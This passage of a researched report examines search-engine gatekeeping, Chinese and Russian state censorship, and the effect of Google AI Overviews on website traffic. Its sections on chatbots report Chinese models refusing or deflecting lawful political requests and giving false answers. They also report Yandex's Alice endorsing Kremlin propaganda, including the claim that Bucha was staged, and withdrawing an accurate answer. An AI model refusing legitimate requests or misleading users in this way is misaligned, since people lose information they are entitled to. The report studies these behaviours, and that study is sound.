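The *Google Spain* case began with Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name, when searched, returned old newspaper notices about a property auction to recover debts. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove results for their own name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public has a strong enough interest in finding it. The page stays online and can still appear in results for other queries, so the remedy is narrower than an ordinary delisting.

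Google decides each removal request. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, most of them Google employees, reported in *Three Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2018) that people had asked Google to remove about 2.4 million web addresses and that it had removed 43% of them. About a third of the addresses were social media or directory pages with personal details. Another fifth belonged to news outlets and government sites, and most of those concerned the person's legal history. After five years the total had reached 3.2 million addresses, and 1,000 requesters, including law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of the requests.

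These figures mean that a private company has made over a million decisions about what the public may find under someone's name. The 57% refusal rate shows that Google does not simply remove whatever people ask it to. It is harder to establish whether its decisions are correct, because publishing the cases would defeat the purpose of the right to be forgotten. In 2020, Sweden's data protection authority fined Google partly for telling website owners which of their pages it had removed from search results.

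| Case | Who decided | Rule | What the public was told | How to challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2017 changes | Google | Favour "authoritative" pages | The aim, but no sites or signals | The announcement offered sites no review |
| RT and Sputnik, 2017 | Google | None specific to the two sites | Schmidt named them; Google then denied re-ranking single sites | No known procedure |
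| RT and Sputnik, 2022 | EU governments; the Commission interpreted the ban | No links or snippets for EU users | The ban itself; Google published the email on search | EU courts |
| DuckDuckGo | DuckDuckGo | Disinformation; later, outside ratings of journalism | A public announcement | Ask the company for reasons and report errors |
| Right to be forgotten | Google, under a court ruling | Inadequate, irrelevant or excessive results for a name | Totals, but not individual cases | The person can go to a regulator or court; publishers have weaker rights |

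Democratic governments have to defend restrictions on speech in court, but companies usually don't have to defend changes to their search rankings. RT faced the harshest measure and had the fullest hearing, before the Grand Chamber of the General Court, while the World Socialist Web Site had nobody to appeal to over a milder one.

### Manual changes inside Google

Two years after Google assured Russia that it did not re-rank individual websites, reporting in The Wall Street Journal called that assurance into question. In November 2019, Grind, Schechner and colleagues published *How Google Interferes With Its Search Algorithms and Changes Your Results*, based on more than 100 interviews and the newspaper's own tests. They reported that Google kept blacklists of sites barred from certain kinds of results, and that its engineers adjusted search suggestions, information panels and news results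 behind the scenes. They also reported that Google had made changes that favoured large businesses over small ones and, in at least one case, had acted on behalf of a major advertiser, eBay.

Google replied that the article relied on "old, incomplete anecdotes" and gave a very inaccurate impression of how the company worked. Much of the reported intervention concerned the boxes and suggestions around the organic results, so it does not directly contradict Google's statements about its ranking, though the distinction hardly matters to someone reading the page. The eBay allegation is the most serious by the working test, because Google publicly denied giving advertisers that kind of help.

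In May 2024 the marketing specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had been accidentally exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The documents list more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems can store about pages and sites. Two of them, "isElectionAuthority" and "isCovidLocalAuthority", are evidently labels for sites that Google treated as authorities on elections and on local Covid information.

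Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or out of context. The labels show that Google had a way to single out sources on two politically charged subjects. The documents do not show which sites had the labels, how much a label affected a site's rank or whether the labels were still in use. They are consistent with Google labeling only state election offices, which would be sensible, or labeling friendly newspapers, which would be a scandal.

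### Audits of partisan bias

Accusations of partisan bias have come from both directions. In June 2016 a video accused Google of removing unflattering search suggestions to help Hillary Clinton, which Google denied. A year later the socialists accused Google of bias against them. Researchers have tried to settle such disputes with audits, in which they collect large numbers of results and check whether they favor one side. An audit can detect a partisan lean but cannot show whether anyone intended it.

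For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues had 187 Americans install software that recorded their search results pages. They scored each website by whether registered Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering shifted the average lean of a page slightly to the right. The lean also varied considerably by query.

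A political lean in the sources that a search engine shows may reflect the quality of those sources. The Economist tested this in *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019), collecting 175,000 links from Google's news results for 31 terms on every day of 2018. It then predicted each publication's share of the links from the size of its audience and ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness. The actual shares matched the predictions well enough that The Economist found no ideological bias. This should persuade anyone who accepts the ratings, but critics who think that fact-checkers lean left will object that the predictions contain the same bias, so the comparison can't detect it.

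In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Robertson and other colleagues recorded what Google showed people and what they clicked during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. People's clicks were more partisan than the results they were shown. Because traffic depends partly on users' choices, traffic figures alone, like those of the left-wing sites in 2017, cannot show how a search engine treats the two sides.

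*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before the American presidential election. Automated browsers that appeared to be in five European countries and 15 American counties entered neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", and collected 4,358 first pages of results. The researchers counted the parties, politicians and issues named in the headlines and web addresses.

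In Europe, all four engines named the radical right more than any other political family. Its share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its previous election result and 17 points above its share of media coverage. In the United States, Google mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy, which most voters care about. The other engines were more balanced on American issues.

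These numbers measure attention, which may be hostile. A left-leaning newspaper's headline warning that the far right is surging would count as a mention of the radical right, while an audit that scores sources would count the same link as left-leaning. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement with earlier studies. Damião and colleagues argue that visibility helps parties whatever the tone, and some of the links led to far-right parties' own websites or Wikipedia pages. The agreement between engines is weaker evidence than it seems, because DuckDuckGo takes most of its links from Bing (DuckDuckGo, 2023). The researchers could not tell whether the pattern came from public interest in these parties, skilful search engine optimisation or a deliberate change by the companies.

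Audits of search suggestions have found smaller differences. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) followed Google's suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians through several rounds and sorted them by topic. Gender, ministerial office and membership of the conservative CSU party were each linked to the topics suggested, but none explained more than about a tenth of the variation. Some of these links could be due to chance, because the study covered so few politicians and made several comparisons.

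Damião and colleagues also asked 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot election questions, though they collected at most 205 answers. Overall, the chatbots were more balanced than the search engines. ChatGPT, which answered without web access, still named the radical right more often than polls or past results would predict, but not more often than the media did. Both chatbots gave the Greens more attention than most of the benchmarks would justify. They also refused to answer some questions, at rates that varied widely between countries.

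## State control of search engines and chatbots in China and Russia

Chinese law makes each internet company responsible for what people can find on its service and leaves the company to work out what to remove. The EU, by contrast, named its target when it delisted RT, and RT could challenge the ban in court.

### The duty on Chinese platforms

*Missing Links* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traces this duty through four sets of rules. The 1997 rules already banned inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, spreading rumours and injuring the reputation of state organs. Later rules also banned slandering "heroes and martyrs". The authorities can fine a company that removes too little or revoke its licence. They also publish the number of reports of banned content on each platform. Baidu, China's largest search engine, had about 26 million in 2021. A company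 that removes too much risks far less, so vague rules encourage it to remove more than the law requires.

Search engines also fill gaps in the national firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Because most web traffic is now encrypted, the firewall can usually block only a whole site, and the user sees a connection error. A search engine can hide a site for one query and show it for another, without showing an error.

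### Google's two attempts

Google opened a filtered Chinese service, google.cn, in January 2006. It argued that an incomplete search engine would serve Chinese users better than none, and it told users when it had removed results from a page. In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China that had targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it was no longer willing to filter. Two months later it began redirecting visitors to its unfiltered Hong Kong site, but China's firewall interfered with sensitive searches there. Baidu lost its only large rival, which had held about a third of the Chinese market.

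In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building another filtered search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The plan met widespread criticism inside and outside the company, as Cox noted in Vice. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

People who favoured such a return sometimes argued that an American company would resist the censors better than a Chinese one. Microsoft's Bing, which stayed in China, is a test of that argument.

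### How Baidu, Bing and Sogou filter

An empty results page can mean that the engine has censored a query or that nothing matches it. Citizen Lab told these apart using queries that should always return results. On Bing, for example, it searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or a suspect phrase. If Bing returned nothing, it had to have a rule against the phrase. Software then cut the text down until only the words that triggered the rule remained.

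Citizen Lab tested eight platforms, including the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Bing, with about 506,000 terms from censorship lists that researchers had found in other Chinese products. It found 60,774 keyword combinations that triggered censorship on at least one platform. Because the terms came from blacklists, this number is a poor measure of how much ordinary searching is affected. Citizen Lab also tested the names of 18,863 people with Wikipedia articles and found that 1,054 were censored on at least one platform. Sogou restricted 282 names, Baidu 219 and Bing 189.

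For nearly all the restricted names, the search engines showed results only from approved websites, mostly state-licensed news outlets. In effect, they delisted every other site for that query. Baidu and Sogou returned no results for the same two people, one of them Xi Jinping's daughter, while Bing returned some results for every name. Of 326 sites that Citizen Lab checked, Bing approved 92. Baidu mainly used two lists of approved sites, one with 70 and the other with 301, and Sogou's shortest list had 13.

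Citizen Lab estimated that Bing censored political and religious subjects more broadly than Baidu did, based on the number of web pages that matched each rule's keywords. Baidu censored slightly more overall because of its rules on pornography and crime. Of Baidu's rules that limited results to approved sites, 559 contained the character for "Xi", and many of these targeted puns and insults. Bing had a single rule that covered every query with that character, so it also restricted searches for an actress called Xi Xue. Microsoft may have put less work into its list, but its users still lost the results. One company's record can't show what Google would have done, but it gives little support to the idea that foreign ownership makes a filtered search engine freer.

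### Wei Zexi and Baidu's paid rankings

Baidu sold prominent positions in its search results to dubious hospitals despite strict political control. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, found a Beijing hospital that had paid to appear near the top of Baidu's results. His family spent about 200,000 yuan on an immunotherapy that did not work. Wei described the experience online before he died in April 2016.

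Public anger led to an official investigation, which concluded that Baidu's paid rankings had made its results less fair and influenced Wei's choice. Regulators ordered Baidu to stop ranking medical advertisers mainly by what they paid, to label advertisements clearly and to limit them to 30% of a page. Baidu also set up a fund of one billion yuan for users who lost money to fraudulent advertisers.

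Chinese state television had exposed unlicensed medical advertisers on Baidu in 2008, eight years earlier. The government could evidently get Baidu to filter a politician's name much faster than to label a cancer advertisement. Patients also had few alternatives to Baidu because Google had left China.

### Yandex's top stories

Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, used to show five headlines at the top of its home page, which made it one of the country's main sources of news. Software chose them from the stories news outlets supplied. A law in force since January 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless they had copied them word for word from outlets registered with Roskomnadzor, the media regulator. Yandex therefore had good reason to drop unregistered outlets.

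Software that promotes widely covered stories will promote whatever the permitted outlets are covering, and the state controls or influences most of those outlets. The law therefore didn't need to specify which story Yandex put first, and Yandex could truthfully say that an algorithm picked the headlines.

Days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex's news service, publicly accused the company of helping to hide the war from Russians. Yandex handed the news service and its home page to VK, a state-linked internet company, later that year.

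*How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025) cites research which found that Yandex amplified pro-Kremlin misinformation and overwhelmingly returned pages claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. But an audit of searches about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine found that every engine tested returned more false stories in Russian. Some of Yandex's slant may therefore come from what people publish in Russian, which any engine would pick up.

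In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors at the steep discount that Moscow required of departing foreign owners. Williams and Carley describe the buyer as an investment fund with close ties to the Kremlin. The sale removed a foreign parent that might have objected to state demands, but Russia had already influenced Yandex's news and search results before the sale, without owning the company.

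### China's rules for AI answers

China extended the same duty to chatbots in the summer of 2023. Under the rules, as described in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal answers and retrain the model to prevent them. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The think tank CEIAS counted 611 registered services by November 2025.

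Officials also check how AI models answer sensitive questions, and can do so before anyone uses the service. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one company, 360, had made its software better at blocking politically sensitive content.

### What Chinese models refuse, omit and get wrong

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating most of them 100 times. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that China has censored elsewhere. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the American ones.

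| Model | Origin | Released or tested as of | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023, before the AI rules took effect | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% |

Some answers were entirely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the firewall and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". The evidence on false answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals, partly because a model can also give a wrong answer when it lacks the relevant information. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but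 the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the 6–10% range of the foreign models.

Chinese training data could explain part of the gap in refusals, because decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese web. If it explained the whole gap, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not refusing just because they were less capable. Pan and Xu say that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM's low refusal rate is consistent with regulation being the cause, but its university origin could also explain the rate.

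*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a way that separates political control from general caution. The researchers asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and recommended official channels. Across four Chinese models, the refusal rate in English was 86.1% for requests set in China and 24.0% for the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the democracy. The American figures suggest that some caution about China has causes other than political control, perhaps concern for the safety of a user there.

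Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could help people act together. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise people. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government.

The models were less discriminating than the human censors, though, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95.2% of the pure criticism as not mobilising, so an inability to tell criticism from mobilisation does not explain the refusals. The developers may have preferred to block too much, for the same reason that search companies do. This puts the government at a disadvantage,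 because it can learn what people are angry about from the criticism it tolerates.

How the models refused depended on the language. In Chinese, they deflected in 23% of their political answers, for example by recommending official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it gave no real help. In English, they did this in about 2%. An audit that counts only outright refusals will therefore overstate how open the models are in Chinese.

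### Baidu's AI answers mostly cite Baidu

Censorship tests use sensitive questions, but a gatekeeper can also influence answers to everyday questions by choosing the sources. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 ordinary English queries, such as what causes an inflamed pancreas, into Chinese. They ran both versions on Baidu and Google in June and July 2026 and recorded the websites cited in the AI answers above the links.

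| Measure | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI answer | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Different websites cited | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of citations going to the top site | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

The Gini coefficient measures source concentration, from 0 if an engine cites every site equally often to nearly 1 if a few sites get nearly all the citations. Baidu's most-cited sites included its own encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform. Li and colleagues counted these as separate sites, so the table understates the share going to Baidu as a company. The European Commission would probably ask whether a search company that cites itself this much is self-preferencing. Baidu could reply that it owns many of the largest collections of general information in Chinese.

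Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers were fairly similar, with a median score of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. A narrow set of sources therefore did not produce very different answers to ordinary questions, although this kind of score could easily miss one important omission. The audit did not test for censorship. The researchers also worked from Milan, so users in China may see different answers.

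### From silence to propaganda in Russian chatbots

At first, Russian chatbots mostly avoided politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. YandexGPT and GigaChat, a model from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Their refusals were often identical stock messages, which suggests a filter outside the model. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many sites had information on the topic and gave a link to a Yandex search.

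*Generic visuality of war?* found that the Russian image generator Kandinsky (2025) produced pictures for only 51% of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while its American rival Midjourney produced them for all. The filters could be clumsy, blocking even some prompts about Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, which is the Kremlin's own term.

Some Russian officials objected to chatbots' refusal to answer political questions. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice and a rival would not say who Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, 2024). He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible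 coward" (The Moscow Times, 2024).

By January 2026 Alice was answering Russian-language questions about the war in Ukraine. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, put seven questions based on Russian war propaganda to six chatbots, including Alice, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Res Publica, a Lithuanian organisation, reports that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English it refused six of the seven questions. The researchers also filmed it starting an accurate answer about Bucha and then withdrawing it. The underlying model could evidently produce the accurate answer, and something else removed it.

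Seven questions are a small sample, and Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the method cannot prove intent. There is also no direct evidence that the officials' complaints changed Alice. The change does show why a low refusal rate can be a bad sign. Alice refused least often in Russian, which would make it seem most open in that language if judged by refusals alone, but it also repeated the most propaganda in Russian.

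### What a user can notice

A refusal is the easiest kind of control to spot. Users learn that the subject is sensitive and can look elsewhere if another service is available. A missing link is much harder to notice, but someone who searches for a dissident on Baidu and gets ten state news sites can at least see whose sites they are.

A fluent answer that leaves something out gives the user almost no sign that anything is missing. Only a reader who already knew who Liu Xiaobo was could catch the mistake in the reply that called him a Japanese scientist, and that reader had little need to ask. Pan and Xu similarly argue that refusals and false answers do the most harm to people looking for basic facts.

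Researchers have trouble detecting omissions too. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out a crime or an achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. By this measure, Baidu's model seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them. However, the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, Baidu's answers were short, and most of the models used for comparison were Western. Citizen Lab could prove that a search rule existed by writing a query that had to return results unless a rule blocked them, but researchers have no equally clean test for omissions in a chatbot's answer.

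### What downloadable weights change

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the company's involvement, an option Baidu never offered for its search index.

A downloaded copy of a Chinese model keeps the restrictions it learned in training, but not the filters that run on the company's computers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents such a filter on DeepSeek's own service, which sometimes replaced an answer with the error message "Content Exists Risk". *InfoOps Bench* (2026) also attributes some blocking to the provider rather than the model. *R1dacted* (2025) examines censorship within DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model itself. A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may therefore import its restrictions without intending to.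 Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen.

People who download a model can also retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Baidu's users could never change its search ranking in this way, so published weights weaken the state's control over a model once it leaves the country. They help people inside China less, because a service offered to the public there still has to register and pass the assessment.

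The country a model is meant for is a poor guide to what it will say. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that developers had adapted from the same base for different languages. In Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly.

A government that controls much of what appears in its language can also have some influence over foreign chatbots that it cannot license or block, because they learn from that text. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese state-coordinated media in training data can affect AI systems that China does not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026),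 GPT, Claude and Gemini judged 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and the balance between Russian and Ukrainian positions shifted with the language. That study does not trace the shift to state media, and people who write in different languages disagree about the war for many reasons.

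## Google's AI Overviews: what changes when a summary stands above the links

Google has made the largest switch from links to written answers so far. People choose to open a chatbot, but an AI Overview appears on the ordinary results page whether or not they asked for one. Google counted more than two billion users of the feature in July 2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Researchers can hide the overview and watch what people do without it, so its effect on websites is unusually well measured.

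### How often an overview appears

Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) tracked their spread by sending the same 11,372 English queries to Google in 2024 and 2025. The study tested the seven countries that had the feature in autumn 2024, and a year later found it in 229 of 243 countries and territories. The exceptions included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba. In the United States, the share of queries that produced an overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same in both years, the increase must have come from changes at Google.

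Other estimates are lower. Pew Research Center researchers found overviews on 18% of searches by a panel of American adults (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Grossman and colleagues found them on 51.5% of a sample of real queries. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found them on 42% of the searches people made during an experiment.

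| Researchers | Period | Queries | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March–April 2025 | All Google searches by 900 American adults | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | August–September 2025 (US) | Fixed list, two-thirds questions | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 real queries from a research dataset | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | Searches by American desktop users | 42% |
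| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions and on only 9.5% of the rest. Fewer than 8% of their queries were questions, compared with two-thirds of those Aral and colleagues used. At those rates, a list with the same share of questions as Aral and colleagues' would show overviews on 46% of queries (0.665 × 64.7% + 0.335 × 9.5%), more than three times what Xu and colleagues measured.

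The Pew panel searched in March 2025, when overviews were probably rarer, and the researchers reconstructed the results pages by repeating the searches in April. Agarwal and Sen's 42% is probably the best estimate of how often people saw overviews in early 2026, because their software recorded each page as the user loaded it. But it excludes phones, and Google has changed the feature since.

### An experiment that removed the overviews

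Agarwal and Sen ran the strongest test of what overviews do to clicks. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to see the usual results page, 374 to see it with every AI Overview removed, and 295 to be sent to Google's conversational AI Mode. When it removed an overview, it moved the links up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

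The results below cover searches for which Google produced an overview. "Clicks" means unpaid clicks to outside websites, including those on links inside the overview. A zero-click search has none.

| Measure | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These figures put the fall in clicks at 38%. The revised results in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) show a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% increase in zero-click searches. A fall of 39.8% means that websites received about 60 clicks for every 100 they would have had, so removing the overviews would raise clicks by 66%. The increase in zero-click searches is also relative. In the earlier version, 72 searches in every 100 ended without a click,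 compared with 54 that would have done so without the overviews.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview. To estimate the loss across all searches, multiply the share of searches affected by the clicks each would otherwise have produced and by the fall:

$$0.42 \times 0.61 \times 0.398 \approx 0.10 \text{ clicks per search}$$

People without overviews made 0.64 clicks per search overall, so the loss is about 16% of all organic clicks. Comparing the two groups directly gives 19% (0.52 clicks against 0.64), but that includes a small difference on searches that don't trigger overviews, which is probably due to chance. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

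Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google places more than 80% of them. There, the top organic link received 0.12 clicks per search with the overview and 0.23 without it. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. This fits the older evidence that position matters, but Google chose where to put each overview, so the lower ones may appear for different kinds of queries.

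Google argues that overviews help people find useful pages and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested the second claim and found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. People with and without overviews also gave their searches similar ratings, about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality and ease. The survey could detect a bad experience, since people sent to AI Mode gave scores of about 3, but it may have missed a small benefit. Someone who gets a fact in five seconds instead of thirty may not remember the time saved when surveyed two weeks later. The survey also did not test whether people had found the right answer.

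People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 organic clicks per search. This result is tentative because many of them removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

### The Pew panel and Wikipedia

Pew found a similar pattern in observational data. Its panel clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Panel members clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an overview, on 26% of visits compared with 16%.

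Questions that trigger overviews might draw fewer clicks anyway, so this comparison alone can't show that overviews caused the difference. Chapekis and colleagues found that the difference persisted after they controlled for the query's length and form and each person's habits. The experiment also provides some evidence that the two kinds of search were not very different to begin with, at least in that sample. With overviews removed, people clicked about as often on searches that would have triggered one (0.61 clicks) as on other searches (0.66).

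Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect on one large website. Americans got overviews by default in May 2024, but Germany and France did not get them that year. The researchers compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. An average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 after it. The German version went from 624 to 557. Both fell, so the relevant figure is how much further English fell:

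$$\frac{3559.10/4222.13}{556.75/624.45} = \frac{0.843}{0.892} \approx 0.945$$

English articles therefore received 5.45% fewer search visits than if they had followed the German trend, and 4.82% fewer than if they had followed the French one. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. These figures, from October 2026, replace an earlier estimate of about 15% that other papers still cite.

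The loss of about 5% and the experiment's 40% could describe the same behaviour, because they measure different things. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 14%. If 42% of their searches produced an overview, as on Aral and colleagues' list in late 2024, the loss on each affected search was about a third. This calculation is very rough, because overviews had also reached Britain and India by then and nobody knows how many searches leading to Wikipedia triggered one. In the Wikipedia study, unlike the experiment, anything else that turned English-language readers away from search after May 2024, such as greater use of chatbots, would count as an effect of overviews.

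Publishers had a similar dispute earlier over news aggregators, which display headlines and short extracts. Research mostly found that aggregators helped publishers. For example, Spanish news sites lost visitors when Google News closed in Spain. Unlike a headline, which gives people a reason to click, an overview can tell them everything they wanted to know.

Overviews may also help some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit supplies data to Google under an agreement, and overviews cite it often. It rarely ranks near the top of the ordinary results, so it has little to lose when people click the top links less.

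### Which websites the overviews cite

If overviews cited mainly famous sites, they would make search more concentrated as well as reducing visits, but studies disagree about whether they do. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited the 1,000 most popular websites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and less popular sites less often. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, with top-1,000 sites making up 36.5% of the sources in overviews and 37.8% of Google's links. The gap was much wider for the first source in each list, at 40.0% for overviews and 52.7% for links. Xu and colleagues, who counted how often each site appeared, also found that overviews spread their citations more widely than the links did.

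| | Aral and colleagues | Grossman and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2024 – November 2025 | 7–8 December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
| Queries | 11,372 in English, mostly questions | 7,439 of several kinds | 7,583 trending queries |
| Place | Up to 243 countries | New Jersey | Virginia |
| Measure | Rank on Cisco's Umbrella list | Rank on the Tranco list | Share going to the most-cited sites |
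| Overviews compared with links | More top-1,000 sites | Fewer top-1,000 sites | Top five sites get 20.0%, not 47.0% |

The popularity lists may explain part of the conflict. Cisco ranks sites by how often computers on its network look up their addresses, while Tranco is a ranking designed for academic research. A site can be in the top 1,000 on one list and not on the other. Geography may also matter, because Aral and colleagues sent English queries from all over the world, while the other two teams searched only from the United States. Google may fall back on large international sites when someone in Kazakhstan asks a question in English.

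Aral and colleagues' result also looks fragile. In their data, 23.3% of the sites cited in overviews were missing from Cisco's list of the top million, against 21.2% of those in ordinary results. If overviews neglect obscure sites, the first figure should be lower than the second, although the averages for individual queries could still point the other way. Xu and colleagues' comparison has a different problem. They counted about 32 links per results page, far more than the ten or so organic links, so their figure for the links probably includes boxes that repeat the same few sites.

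The evidence therefore does not show that overviews generally favour big websites, and the more recent American data suggest a slight tilt away from them. The evidence that overviews use different sources from the links below them is much stronger. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the combined sources appeared in both the links and the overview, so a website can rank well in Google and still be left out of the overview. Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear anywhere on the first page of results.

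A citation also brings a site far fewer readers than a link used to. If people click a cited source on 1% of visits to a results page, a small site gains few readers when an overview cites it. Overviews could cite a wider range of sites while almost every site got fewer visitors.

Researchers also disagree about the quality of the sources that overviews cite. Aral and colleagues, who had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, found that overviews cited more low-credibility, centrist and right-leaning sites than appeared among the links, and fewer left-leaning ones. Xu and colleagues, using different ratings that covered about half of the sites, found the sources in overviews more credible, with an average score of 0.73 out of 1 compared with 0.61 for the links. On questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found almost no difference, with 11.4% of the rated sources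 in overviews and 10.6% of those in the links having questionable credibility.

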